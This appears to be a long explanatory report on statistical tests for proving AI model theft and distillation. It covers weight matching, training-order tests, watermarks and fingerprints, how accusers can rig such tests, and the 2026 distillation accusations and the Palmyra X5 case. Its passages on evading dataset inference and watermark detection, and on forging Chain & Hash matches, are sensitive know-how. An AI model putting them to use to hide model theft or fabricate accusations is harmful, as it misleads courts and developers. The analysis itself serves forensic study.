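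They also found that the output comparison of Nikolić and colleagues can falsely link independent models. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained separately, one on the full Pile and the other on a deduplicated version. Given passages from the Pile as prompts, they chose the same next token 80% of the time, while one of them matched its own fine-tuned derivative 77% of the time. With the original control models, the z-test linked the independent pair with a p-value of about 0.00001. The order test did not link them, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 depending on which model's training order it used.

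The order of the training data can remain detectable after much further training. OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test using 64 million tokens of queries still detected the order of that pass with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later version trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, and detecting the order of its first pass took 256 million tokens of queries, for a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

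If a service returns only text, the owner can give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. With three million passages from OLMo's training data and one attempt per passage, the p-value was 0.00016. Four attempts lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are usually enough for a p-value below 0.001 when probabilities are available. The queries would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The owner also has to disclose training passages and their order to anyone who checks the result. To limit this, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only data the owner is willing to reveal, such as the relative order of Wikipedia articles, which contain no private text.

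### When the owner has only text

An owner may suspect that a social media account runs on their model but be unable to query it. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two methods that use only the account's posts.

The method that needs less computation searches the posts for sequences of up to eight tokens that also occur in the owner's training data. It counts the matches with each batch of training data and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The p-value again comes from the shuffle, and no retraining is necessary. Kuditipudi and colleagues say the method needs several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest it needs more. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and to 0.002 with 6.4 million. A single account is unlikely to write that much. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider the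 method more useful for estimating how much of a platform's text comes from one model.

The alternative needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to retrain. Starting from a late checkpoint, the owner repeats the last part of training several times, each time with the data in a new random order. If the posts came from the owner's model, they should be more probable under the original than under the retrained versions. The statistic is

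z = (log-probability under the original − average under the retrained versions) / s

where s is the standard deviation among the retrained versions. In experiments with very small models that write children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens.

Those p-values are approximate, because calculating them requires assuming that z follows a normal distribution. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked this assumption on the small models and found that it gave conservative p-values. It is much less safe for their larger experiment with OLMo 2, which had only two retrained versions. For the model with seven billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, which corresponds to a z of about 3. But a standard deviation estimated from two values is very imprecise, and using the t distribution to allow for this would raise the p-value to about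 0.12. The exact method, which ranks the original against the retrained versions, cannot give a p-value below 1/3 when there are only two of them. An exact p-value of 0.01 would require 99 retrained versions.

The table sets out what each test requires.

| Test | What the owner needs | What the suspect must provide | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | Own weights | Weights, with the same architecture | Exact |
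| Robust matching | Own weights | Weights | Approximate |
| *SeedPrints* | Own weights | Outputs on random input vectors | Approximate |
| Order of training data, by query | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or many sampled tokens | Exact |
| Order of training data, from text | Training data in order | Usually over a million tokens of text | Exact |
| Retraining on reshuffled data | Training data in order, a late checkpoint, computing time | A few hundred tokens of text | Approximate |

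### What dependence leaves open

An exact p-value accounts for chance, but its null hypothesis may not be the one the owner cares about. Under Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis, a model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as independent. Renumbering the teacher's hidden units would not change its answers, so the student learns nothing about the order of those units. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments with small language models, their score also failed to separate distilled students, which averaged 0.002, from independent models, which averaged 0.003. A high p-value on these tests is therefore not evidence for or against distillation, which needs separate tests.

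A low p-value from a weights test does not show whether the suspect model came from the owner's, the owner's came from the suspect, or both came from a third model. For example, Orca 2 and Vicuna 1.5 are both fine-tuned from Llama 2, so Zhu and colleagues' tests link them even though neither developer needed the other's model. An owner whose product is a fine-tuned version of a public model would get a low p-value for every other product built on that model. Zhu and colleagues leave distinguishing these cases to future work, and Thakur and Khoury say that the direction of copying has to be determined from other records, such as the release dates in the Pangu case.

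The order of training data can provide some evidence of which model influenced the other. A model that existed before the owner shuffled the data cannot be correlated with the shuffle. Another company's model that shares only a public ancestor with the owner's cannot be either, as long as the owner tests the order from their own stage of training and not the ancestor's. If the suspect does correlate with that order, the owner's training must have influenced it.

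Even when the p-value is exact, the suspect may not contain the owner's weights. The developers of Pythia trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order. Testing against that order gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the one with 12 billion. The owner of the larger model could therefore "detect" the smaller one, although the two were trained separately. Anyone who follows a published training order can produce the same result without copying a model, so an owner who relies on this test should be able to show that the order was not public when the suspect was trained.

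## Can an accuser rig the test, or a thief escape it?

Even an exact p-value is valid only if the accuser tells the truth about the random draw. In the test based on the order of training data, a dishonest accuser could query the suspect model first, sort the passages by how well the model predicts them, and present that list as the original training order. The correlation would be perfect and the p-value tiny. Most tests for model theft can be rigged in some similar way, because the accuser supplies the evidence.

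### What the judge checks

In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the accuser gives the judge a source model, a set of inputs with expected answers, and a commitment to both. The judge checks that the source and suspect models each give enough of the expected answers. The judge also checks that the evidence matches the commitment, and that the commitment is older than any the suspect has made for its own model.

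A commitment is a short code that a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. The accuser publishes the code through a trusted timestamping service and keeps the file secret. When the accuser later produces the file, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. Finding a different file with the same code is computationally infeasible, so the accuser cannot change the evidence after the timestamped date.

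Without this step, some tests prove nothing. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint of 192 questions, each with two acceptable answers. A secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1, and the resulting bits encode the owner's identifier. An accuser who chose the key after reading the suspect model's answers could make them encode any identifier. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a watermark, a signal that the owner plants in a model and the judge reads from the model's internal states. None of 30,000 random keys passed the test, but a key chosen to fit a model after someone had inspected it could pass.

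Liu and colleagues found that most of the schemes they surveyed do not mention timestamps, and they knew of no model that had one. An accuser could therefore build evidence directly against a product already on sale.

### Evidence prepared in advance

A timestamp rules out evidence tailored to one suspect, but not evidence that would match almost any model. An accuser could commit today to questions that most models answer alike, wait for a competitor to release a model, and then accuse the competitor of theft. The date and the matches would be genuine, but the claim that an independent model would not match would be false.

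A judge would notice obviously easy questions, so Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to cause mistakes. Separately trained models often make the same mistake on the same altered picture, so a shared mistake can look like good evidence of copying when no copying took place. An accuser can look for pictures that mislead several models and expect them to mislead the accused model too.

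They tested four watermarks and two fingerprinting methods this way. One of the fingerprinting methods was dataset inference. Each false claim used 100 pictures, which the accuser prepared without access to the suspect model. The suspect models were classifiers trained on CIFAR10 and on ten classes from ImageNet, plus Rekognition, a commercial Amazon service that recognises features of faces. For Rekognition, the accuser used a model trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

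The table gives results for suspect models whose architecture and training data both differed from the accuser's. The match rates cover the five schemes that count matching answers. The last two columns show how many of the six schemes accepted the false claim, first with the cut-off at the average score of independent and copied models, then with the cut-off at the score of the lowest-scoring copy.

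| Innocent suspect | Match rate | Accepted at average cut-off | Accepted at lowest-copy cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 classifier | 69–94% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| ImageNet classifier | 73–88% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Liu and colleagues write that only one scheme ever withstood the stricter cut-off, but their figures show that a second also did on CIFAR10, where a match rate of 69.3% fell short of the required 76.0%.

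The contrast was clearest for dataset inference, whose effect size for Rekognition rose from 0% with honest evidence to 99.9% with altered pictures, on a normalised scale. The 0% result meant that Amazon had probably not trained on CelebA. To get the higher figure, the accuser changed the "private" pictures so that they lay further from the decision boundaries of any competent model. The t-test then correctly detected the difference the accuser had created between the private and public pictures.

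A false claim can succeed even when the accuser's model is less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR10, an accuser's model with 75% accuracy was enough for a false claim against a suspect model with 86% accuracy to succeed under all six schemes at the average cut-off. The accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, and Liu and colleagues note that this requirement may protect models trained on rare or private data.

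### What a judge can do about it

The most practical remedy Liu and colleagues propose is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's evidence on them. If the test flags them all as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. This measures false positives on the accuser's own evidence rather than on evidence from honest accusers. An accuser who could make repeated claims might learn enough about the judge's models to prepare evidence that doesn't lead the test to flag them, so they suggest limiting the number of claims or making them costly. The check also needs timestamps. Without them, an accuser can make evidence that leads the test to flag only the suspect model, and the check won't catch it.

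Alternatively, the judge can generate the test inputs if a dispute arises. With a fingerprint extracted from a finished model, the owner then has to commit only to the model. This does not work for dataset inference, because the accuser could have altered the private data before training on it.

An innocent developer can also train a model to resist altered pictures. On CIFAR10, this reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1% and training took 3 to 30 times as long. The reduced match rate was still above the average cut-off of 29% for one of the six schemes.

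Language-model fingerprinting has the same weakness. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists false claims among the problems of existing language-model fingerprints. Its method calculates a fingerprint from the attention weights alone, so the accuser has no inputs to choose. But the accuser still chooses how to compare the weights, and that choice can produce a false accusation even if the accuser is honest.

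### Twenty honest tries

Suppose an accuser compares four kinds of weight matrix in two models and summarises each kind in five ways. That makes 20 statistics. If the tries are independent and the accuser tests each at α = 0.05, the probability that an innocent model fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If an accuser tests 20 independent summaries of a model's weights at the 5% level and reports only the smallest p-value, 64% of innocent models would be falsely flagged. Half of all innocent models would have a smallest p-value below 0.034. Summaries of the same weights usually overlap, which makes the true false-positive rate lower than 64%, but it is still above 5% unless all 20 tests always agree.

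An accuser may bias the test in good faith. After an inconclusive result, it is easy to find a technical reason why the first statistic was a poor choice, but people rarely look for such a reason after a success. This bias can arise even if the accuser calculates only one p-value. An accuser who plots the weights of two models and tests only the pair of curves that looks alike has already searched the other pairs by eye.

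Choosing the questions after seeing the answers makes the test even more misleading. An innocent model with a 25% chance of matching on each question will match on about 25 out of 100. If the accuser presents ten of those 25 as the whole test, the p-value appears to be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

To prevent this, the accuser can commit to the statistic, samples, control models, rules for discarding bad responses and threshold before querying the suspect. The accuser then gets only one try, so the p-value is again the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance. To use all 20 statistics, the accuser can list them in advance and require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the same correction as for testing many suspects.

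Because a commitment hides its contents, an accuser could also register many plans and reveal only the one that worked. In the main test of Riaño and colleagues, a key has 64 bits and passes if at least 51 match. If the bits of an innocent model behaved like coin flips, a random key would pass about once in a million attempts. An accuser who registered 10,000 keys would then have about a 1% chance that at least one passed against a given innocent model. The judge therefore needs to see every commitment the accuser has made.

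An accuser who has already explored the data can commit to a plan and test it on fresh samples. But if an innocent suspect really resembles the owner's model on one of the 20 statistics, fresh samples will confirm the resemblance. The accuser should therefore run the same search on every control model, record the best result for each, and compare the suspect's best result with those.

Fixing the test plan in advance also doesn't correct a false null hypothesis. Even under a plan registered years earlier, dataset inference would have flagged as stolen the innocent CIFAR10 model trained on the other half of the data.

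### A target chosen in advance

Many fingerprinting tests compare the suspect's outputs with those of the owner's model and call the suspect derived if the outputs are close enough. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FIT-Print* that an accuser can choose unusually easy inputs, on which every competent model gives the same confident answer. They tried this on three tests, ModelDiff, Zest and SAC. With ModelDiff, the distance between independent models and the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on dog photographs, below the average of 0.108 for real derivatives. With Zest, independent models moved closer to the source but stayed further away than the average derivative, so whether a false claim succeeds depends on the cut-off. SAC barely separated the two groups on dog photographs even before the attack.

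FIT-Print requires the outputs to encode a pattern that the owner registers beforehand. In the experiments, this was a logo of 16 by 16 black or white squares, or 256 bits. The owner adjusts the test inputs until the source model's outputs reproduce the logo. A suspect model counts as derived from the source model if at most 80 of its 256 bits are wrong. If each bit from an independent model were a fair coin flip, the probability of so few errors would be about one in a billion.

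The test recognised all 48 derived models and flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent ones, although all the models in those comparisons came from only four originals. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser by adjusting the inputs to suit independent models as well, but those models still had too many wrong bits to be flagged. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the test resists false claims.

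The one-in-a-billion figure is less well supported than these results. When the suspect model returned only its top answer, independent models had an average of 36.9% wrong bits in one version of the method, rather than the 50% expected from coin flips. If every bit had that error rate independently, roughly 3% of independent models would fail the test. None did in the experiments, but the stated rate depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. That assumption also applies to randomly chosen inputs, and a dishonest accuser would choose them carefully.

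A test that requires particular answers is harder to rig, but rigging is still possible. Two of the watermarks that Liu and colleagues attacked required a specific wrong answer, and image classifiers that had not been stolen still gave that answer for 69% to 100% of the test pictures.

Who chooses the target also matters. In the version of FIT-Print based on ModelDiff, each bit depends on how much altering a picture changes the model's output. An unaltered picture gives a 1 on every model, so a target made entirely of 1s would match every model. A judge would reject that target on sight, but might not recognise a subtler rigged one. Random noise also worked as a target in the experiments, so the method does not depend on a recognisable logo.

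### Letting a hash choose the answers

Chain & Hash prevents the owner from choosing the answers. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026), the owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner hashes that question together with the full set of questions and the response list. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the expected response. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give those ten responses. Rewording one question changes all ten hashes, so the owner cannot steer an individual answer.

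A suspect counts as derived if it gives at least two of the ten expected responses. An innocent model's reply to a question may be entirely predictable, but the hash will select that reply at most once in 256 times, provided that no response on the list is the beginning of another. For an honest owner, the false-positive rate is therefore at most

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ = 0.0007

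Like the bound for Nasery and colleagues' randomly chosen answers, this bound of 0.0007 holds for any innocent model. It relies only on the hash behaving like a random draw. Russinovich and colleagues give a much lower rate of 0.000045, but this is an estimate for typical models. They assume a one in 1,000 chance of matching on each question, based on measurements of four models before fingerprinting.

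*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes an outside re-run of the method, which used a reconstructed response list because the official release was incomplete. Three models with the fingerprint gave seven, eight and nine of the ten expected responses. Three models without it gave none across thirty questions in total, which is too few to tell the two false-positive rates apart.

A dishonest accuser can still choose the questions. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery is infeasible because the chance of guessing all k answers is (1/256)ᵏ, but an accusation needs only two matches. The accuser could write ten questions to which most models reply "Sure", then keep rewording one of them until the hash assigns "Sure" to at least two. By the calculation above, this would take about 1,500 attempts on average, and a computer can hash each attempt almost instantly. A timestamp would not help,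 because the accuser could do this before committing.

Requiring eight matches would raise the number of attempts needed to about 4 × 10¹⁷, but the test would miss more real copies, since only two of the ten fingerprints survived in one experiment on evasion. A better fix would be to add a public random number to the hash after the owner has committed to the questions and the response list. The number would be drawn only after that commitment, so the accuser would have one attempt instead of 1,500. The judge could also detect the trick by testing their own independent models, which would reply "Sure" as well.

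If two parties each find their own fingerprint in a model, Russinovich and colleagues give priority to whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and adds its own fingerprint would lose, because the original developer's fingerprint should already be in the company's first release.

### What escape costs a thief

Szyller and colleagues also tested whether a thief could evade dataset inference. They trained a model on the owner's entire private dataset, using the same architecture but a training method chosen to avoid detection. The table compares this model with one trained normally on the same data. Both results come from Blind Walk with ten private images.

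| Dataset | Training | Effect size | p-value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 1.59 | 10⁻²¹ | 92% |
| CIFAR10 | Evasive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 86% |
| CIFAR100 | Ordinary | 1.58 | 10⁻³¹ | 73% |
| CIFAR100 | Evasive | 0.11 | 0.43 | 60% |

The test was inconclusive on both datasets, even though the thief had used every private image. Evading it lowered the model's accuracy, particularly on CIFAR100, where the loss was 13 percentage points. Szyller and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a thief could now evade the test with a smaller loss. They found that letting Blind Walk search further did not restore detection, but they did not try MinGD, which uses the model's weights.

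Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. The innocent CIFAR10 model in the split-data experiment had an effect size of 1.14, more than nine times that of the evasive copy. Even if the scales of the two experiments differ somewhat, a threshold low enough to flag the copy would almost certainly flag the innocent model too.

An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence of innocence if the suspect might have tried to evade the test. Suppose the test detects 90% of ordinary copies and wrongly flags 5% of innocent models, and that half of all thieves evade it so well that their models are flagged no more often than innocent ones. If the probability of theft was 50% before the test, an inconclusive result lowers it to about 36%. If no thief could evade the test, it would fall to about 10%.

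## Can a test show distillation, and what did the public accusations rest on?

Distillation is harder to prove than copying because the student model shares only the teacher's way of answering, not its weights. The student's developer starts with random weights or another model's and trains them on the teacher's answers. The exact tests of Zhu and colleagues therefore count the student as independent, and dataset inference gave its weakest results against attackers who had only queried the owner's model.

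A model can pick up the same habits even if its developer never queried a rival's model. People post chatbot conversations on forums, release collections of them as training data and fill ordinary websites with AI-written text. A developer who gathers web pages will train on some of this text, and the resulting model may repeat the rival model's common phrases or even give its name when asked to identify itself. A fair test for distillation has to avoid flagging such models.

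### Watermarks that pass to the student

One kind of test requires the owner to watermark everything the model writes before the theft, then check whether the suspect model has learned the watermark. As Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, a language model often has several suitable next words and normally picks one using a random number. A watermarking model instead picks using a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

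*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that student models trained on watermarked text keep a trace of the watermark in their output. Its black-box test checks whether the student uses the words favoured by the watermark's key unusually often when the preceding words also occur in the teacher's text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) found that this test loses most of its power if the watermark depends on a longer stretch of preceding text, or if the thief restricts the teacher to its most likely words.

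Their replacement compares texts through a small "probe" model. For each answer from the suspect, the owner calculates the probe's gradient, which is the change in weights that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. The owner averages these gradients, then does the same for teacher text written with the real key and for teacher text written with each of 999 decoy keys that the service never used. After removing the directions that clean models have in common, the owner measures how closely the suspect's gradient points towards each key's. The p-value is

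p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

The real key and the decoys come from the same random generator, so the output of a model that never trained on the watermarked text is no more likely to match the real key than any decoy. As with a shuffled training order, the p-value is therefore exact, but only on average over the keys the owner might have drawn.

Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into 24 kinds of student model, using 1,900 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how many of the 1,200 students each test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

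| Length of text that sets each choice | Chang and colleagues' test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

They attribute most of the misses to students that failed to learn mathematics, which would mean that a thief can escape detection only by failing to gain the skill it tried to steal. That explanation is broadly right for the weakest students. But Qwen3-8B-Base, a strong student, solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the test still caught only 24% of its copies in the three-token setting.

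Other experiments suggest easier ways to evade the test. With three tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, detection was no better than chance when watermarked text made up a tenth or less of the fine-tuning data, and exceeded 90% only when it made up three-quarters. Further fine-tuning on clean text about general reasoning weakened detection even more. In the easiest setting, with one token and a 5% threshold, it reduced the share of students the test detected from 100% to 3%, though the 2024 test still detected 39%. The extra training also raised the students' accuracy by almost five percentage points, so a thief might well do it anyway. Light compression and further training by reinforcement learning did not hide the watermark.

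The owner also has to guess which capability the thief wanted to copy. Again with three tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught the same students 83% of the time on problems from the original mathematics collection, but only 4% of the time on code and 1% on general chat.

A positive result shows that the suspect trained on text written with the owner's key, but not how its developer got that text. Chang and colleagues assume that the key can reach a suspect only through distillation. Anthropic says its watermark identifies no user, and it applies the watermark to every customer's text, so watermarked Claude text will end up on the public web. Given the results for small fractions, a little of this text in the training data probably wouldn't trigger the test. But a model fine-tuned on a published collection of Claude conversations could test positive even if its developer had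 never opened an account.

Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, for future models, to comply with the EU AI Act. That was too late to cover most of the text at issue in the year's accusations. The watermark is also sparser in code, where the wording often has to be exact, and Anthropic says coding is one of the abilities its rivals were after.

### Tests without a watermark

Most attempts to identify a model's teacher from unmarked text rank the candidate teachers. Chen and Du (2026), in the short conference paper *Poster*, say that the previous year's methods measure how similar the suspect model is to each candidate and report a score or a ranking. Even a model distilled from none of the candidates will be more similar to one than to the others, so ranking first does not provide a false-positive rate.

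Chen and Du get a p-value by training models both with and without distillation. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a Qwen model's step-by-step reasoning about a set of questions, and another 50 on the reference answers to the same questions. Then they measured how well each copy predicted the Qwen model's reasoning. On a single question the two groups overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.67. Combining the evidence from 500 questions separated them completely.

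The p-value comes from the suspect's rank among the 50 independent copies, so it cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. At that level the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. At the 0.05 level it also flagged students trained on paraphrased reasoning, though their scores moved closer to those of the independent models.

This may do little to protect a real developer from a false accusation. All 50 independent copies came from one base model and one training procedure, and none was trained on reasoning written by anyone else. A company's model that had been fine-tuned on another model's published reasoning, or on worked solutions by people, would probably predict the Qwen model's reasoning better than copies given only reference answers. Even if the 50 copies did represent innocent developers, finding no false positives among them is consistent with a false-positive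 rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence.

The test needs no watermark, but it requires logs of the suspect's queries, which Chen and Du assume the owner has and can reuse in the test.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a test that needs neither. The owner puts the same queries to the suspect and to several reference models, and the teacher scores each output by how likely it would have been to write it. If the suspect learned from the teacher, its outputs should score higher than the references'. The p-value comes from a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. This p-value accounts for the choice of queries but not the choice of reference models. A suspect that picked up the teacher's style from the web would also score higher than references that had not, and with enough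 queries the test would reject the null hypothesis.

| Test | What the owner needs before the theft | What the p-value is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, 2024 | Watermarked outputs | A formula for chance agreement with the key |
| Chang and colleagues | Watermarked outputs | Rank among decoy keys |
| Chen and Du | Logging of customers' queries | Rank among models built for comparison |
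| *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* | Nothing | Differences from reference models |

### What the accusers published

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

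The evidence consists of account records and some intelligence from other companies. Anthropic says it linked the traffic to each developer "with high confidence" through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It also says that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

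If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of who was using Claude, whereas a statistical test on a model could never identify a researcher. But the records do not show which answers went into which model, or how much difference the answers made. A developer collecting training data would switch to the new model as MiniMax did, but so might any heavy user. The totals may also include other traffic, since Anthropic says one network of resellers mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

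Anthropic reports no test on the accused companies' models and no error rate. The "behavioral fingerprinting" it mentions is software that looks for suspicious patterns in traffic to Claude. This software has the same base-rate problem as a test run on many suspect models. The names and profiles can help rule out false alarms, but only Anthropic can see them.

In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory was behind 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

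In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also say that Moonshot used "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

| Accusation in 2026 | Accused | Scale stated | Kind of evidence |
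|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges | Account records, partners' reports |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 25,000 accounts, 29 million exchanges | Account records |
| White House, July | Moonshot | "Large-scale" | Official statement |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | The same four, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens | Official attribution |

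The agencies go further than Anthropic did in February by connecting particular American models with particular Chinese ones. Their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and abilities, but no test result that would let an outsider check the connection. Outsiders can check the dates, and some do not fit. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used it for a later update, but not in the period stated.

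The agencies also say that MiniMax used the coding tool Claude Code for its own software development, which is not distillation. That use may have broken Anthropic's rules on access from China, but a count of exchanges that included it would overstate how much text went into training.

Sceptics focused on the lack of evidence connecting the accusations to the model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some drew attention to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. A developer can both innovate and distil, but distillation might then be only one of several factors in a company's progress, which is a much weaker claim than the agencies'.

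### A test that the logs would allow

An owner with logs could test the suspect model itself, without the problem of public web text. Claude samples each answer at random from many possible ones, so Anthropic can put a logged question to the same version of Claude again and get a fresh answer that the suspect never received. A model that trained on the logged answer should tend to predict it better than the fresh one, while a model that only learned Claude's style should predict both equally well on average.

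If the suspect never trained on the logged answers, they are exchangeable with the fresh ones, so the p-value would be exact without any control models. If the owner compared one logged and one fresh answer for each of 10,000 questions, and the suspect assigned a higher probability to the logged answer 52% of the time, the p-value would be about 0.00003. With millions of logged exchanges, the owner could detect a preference of a fraction of a percentage point.

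This requires token probabilities from the suspect, which anyone can calculate if its developer has published the weights. It also requires the old version of Claude with its original settings, and the owner must not select logged answers because the suspect predicts them well. A null result would be weak evidence against distillation if the developer had rewritten the answers or used only a few of them. But a positive result would show that Claude's answers to those accounts had reached the model. Account records alone cannot show this.

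### One small distance for Palmyra X5

A separate case in 2026 rested entirely on outputs. It concerned Palmyra X5, a language model from the American company Writer. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, advertises the model's "novel transformer architecture" on its page *Writer*. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that the model offered there answered trivial questions almost exactly like Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba.

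Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. The most common answers differed from model to model, and one Qwen model always answered 42 when asked for a number between 1 and 100. Bruckner gave most models each of 40 prompts 30 times and compared the distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). The survey cost less than $35.

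| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers, median | 0.140 |
| Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B | 0.141 |
| Same model from two different providers, median | 0.227 |
| Two different models, median | 0.463 |

Palmyra X5 was closer to Qwen than many models are to copies of themselves hosted by another company. Bruckner calls Palmyra and Qwen "distributionally indistinguishable", which may be slightly too strong. Each half of a model's answers is a small sample, and small samples exaggerate distances. If the figure for Palmyra comes from the full samples, as Bruckner's definition of distance suggests, two full samples from one model should have been less than 0.140 apart.

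Bruckner gives no p-value for the match. The study's published error rate is 7.3%, measured at the cut-off where the test wrongly accepts false identity claims as often as it wrongly rejects true ones. This rate suits a customer who checks one named model, but Bruckner compared every model with every other. At that cut-off, each model would falsely match about 12 of the other 164. A distance of 0.141 is far inside the cut-off, so its false-positive rate must be much lower than 7.3%, but readers need to know that rate to assess a claim about one pair out of 13,530.

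The method is also unreliable at identifying ancestry in general. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to its documented family only 59.5% of the time. One Nvidia model, a known derivative of Llama, came out closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. Models from Xiaomi and InclusionAI also landed among the Qwen models, so a general resemblance to Qwen is weak evidence. An almost perfect match is much stronger evidence, and the simplest explanation is that the service was running Qwen or a lightly modified version of it when Bruckner tested it in July 2026. Bruckner did not measure how closely a model trained on Qwen's answers would match Qwen, so distillation remains possible.

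Writer's own description of Palmyra X5 doesn't fit the Qwen model that Bruckner matched. Writer says in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, which predates Bruckner's paper, that it trained Palmyra X5 on four trillion tokens of text and that 50 billion parameters are active at a time. The Qwen model has 22 billion active parameters. Writer launched Palmyra X5 in April 2025, according to Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025). The version of Qwen that Bruckner matched dates from July 2025, so the original Palmyra X5 can't have come from it. But OpenRouter gives January 2026 as the release date for its listing, and a company can change the model behind a name.

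Bruckner did not contact the companies before publication, and presents the findings as statistical deviations that may have innocent causes, not as accusations of fraud. No public reply from Writer has come to light. Writer was open about building its next model, Palmyra X6, on GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, as SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) reports. That does not show how Writer built X5. Even a proven link between X5 and Qwen would not amount to theft, because Alibaba released Qwen3 235B under a licence that allows commercial use. The complaint would be that Writer had misdescribed its product.

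### What a court would ask

US federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions for the judge to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, and what its known or potential error rate is. The Court set no maximum rate, so a judge can admit a method that is wrong 5% of the time and exclude one that yields a tiny p-value but has never been tested on innocent models.

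An expert who relied on Chang and colleagues' test could give a false-positive rate that follows from the random choice of key. With Chen and Du's test, the expert could give a rate of 2%, but the other side would ask whether results from 50 versions of one small Llama model apply to its own model. A company can present account records through an employee who explains how it keeps them, but if its case depends on software that classified the traffic, that software's error rate matters too.

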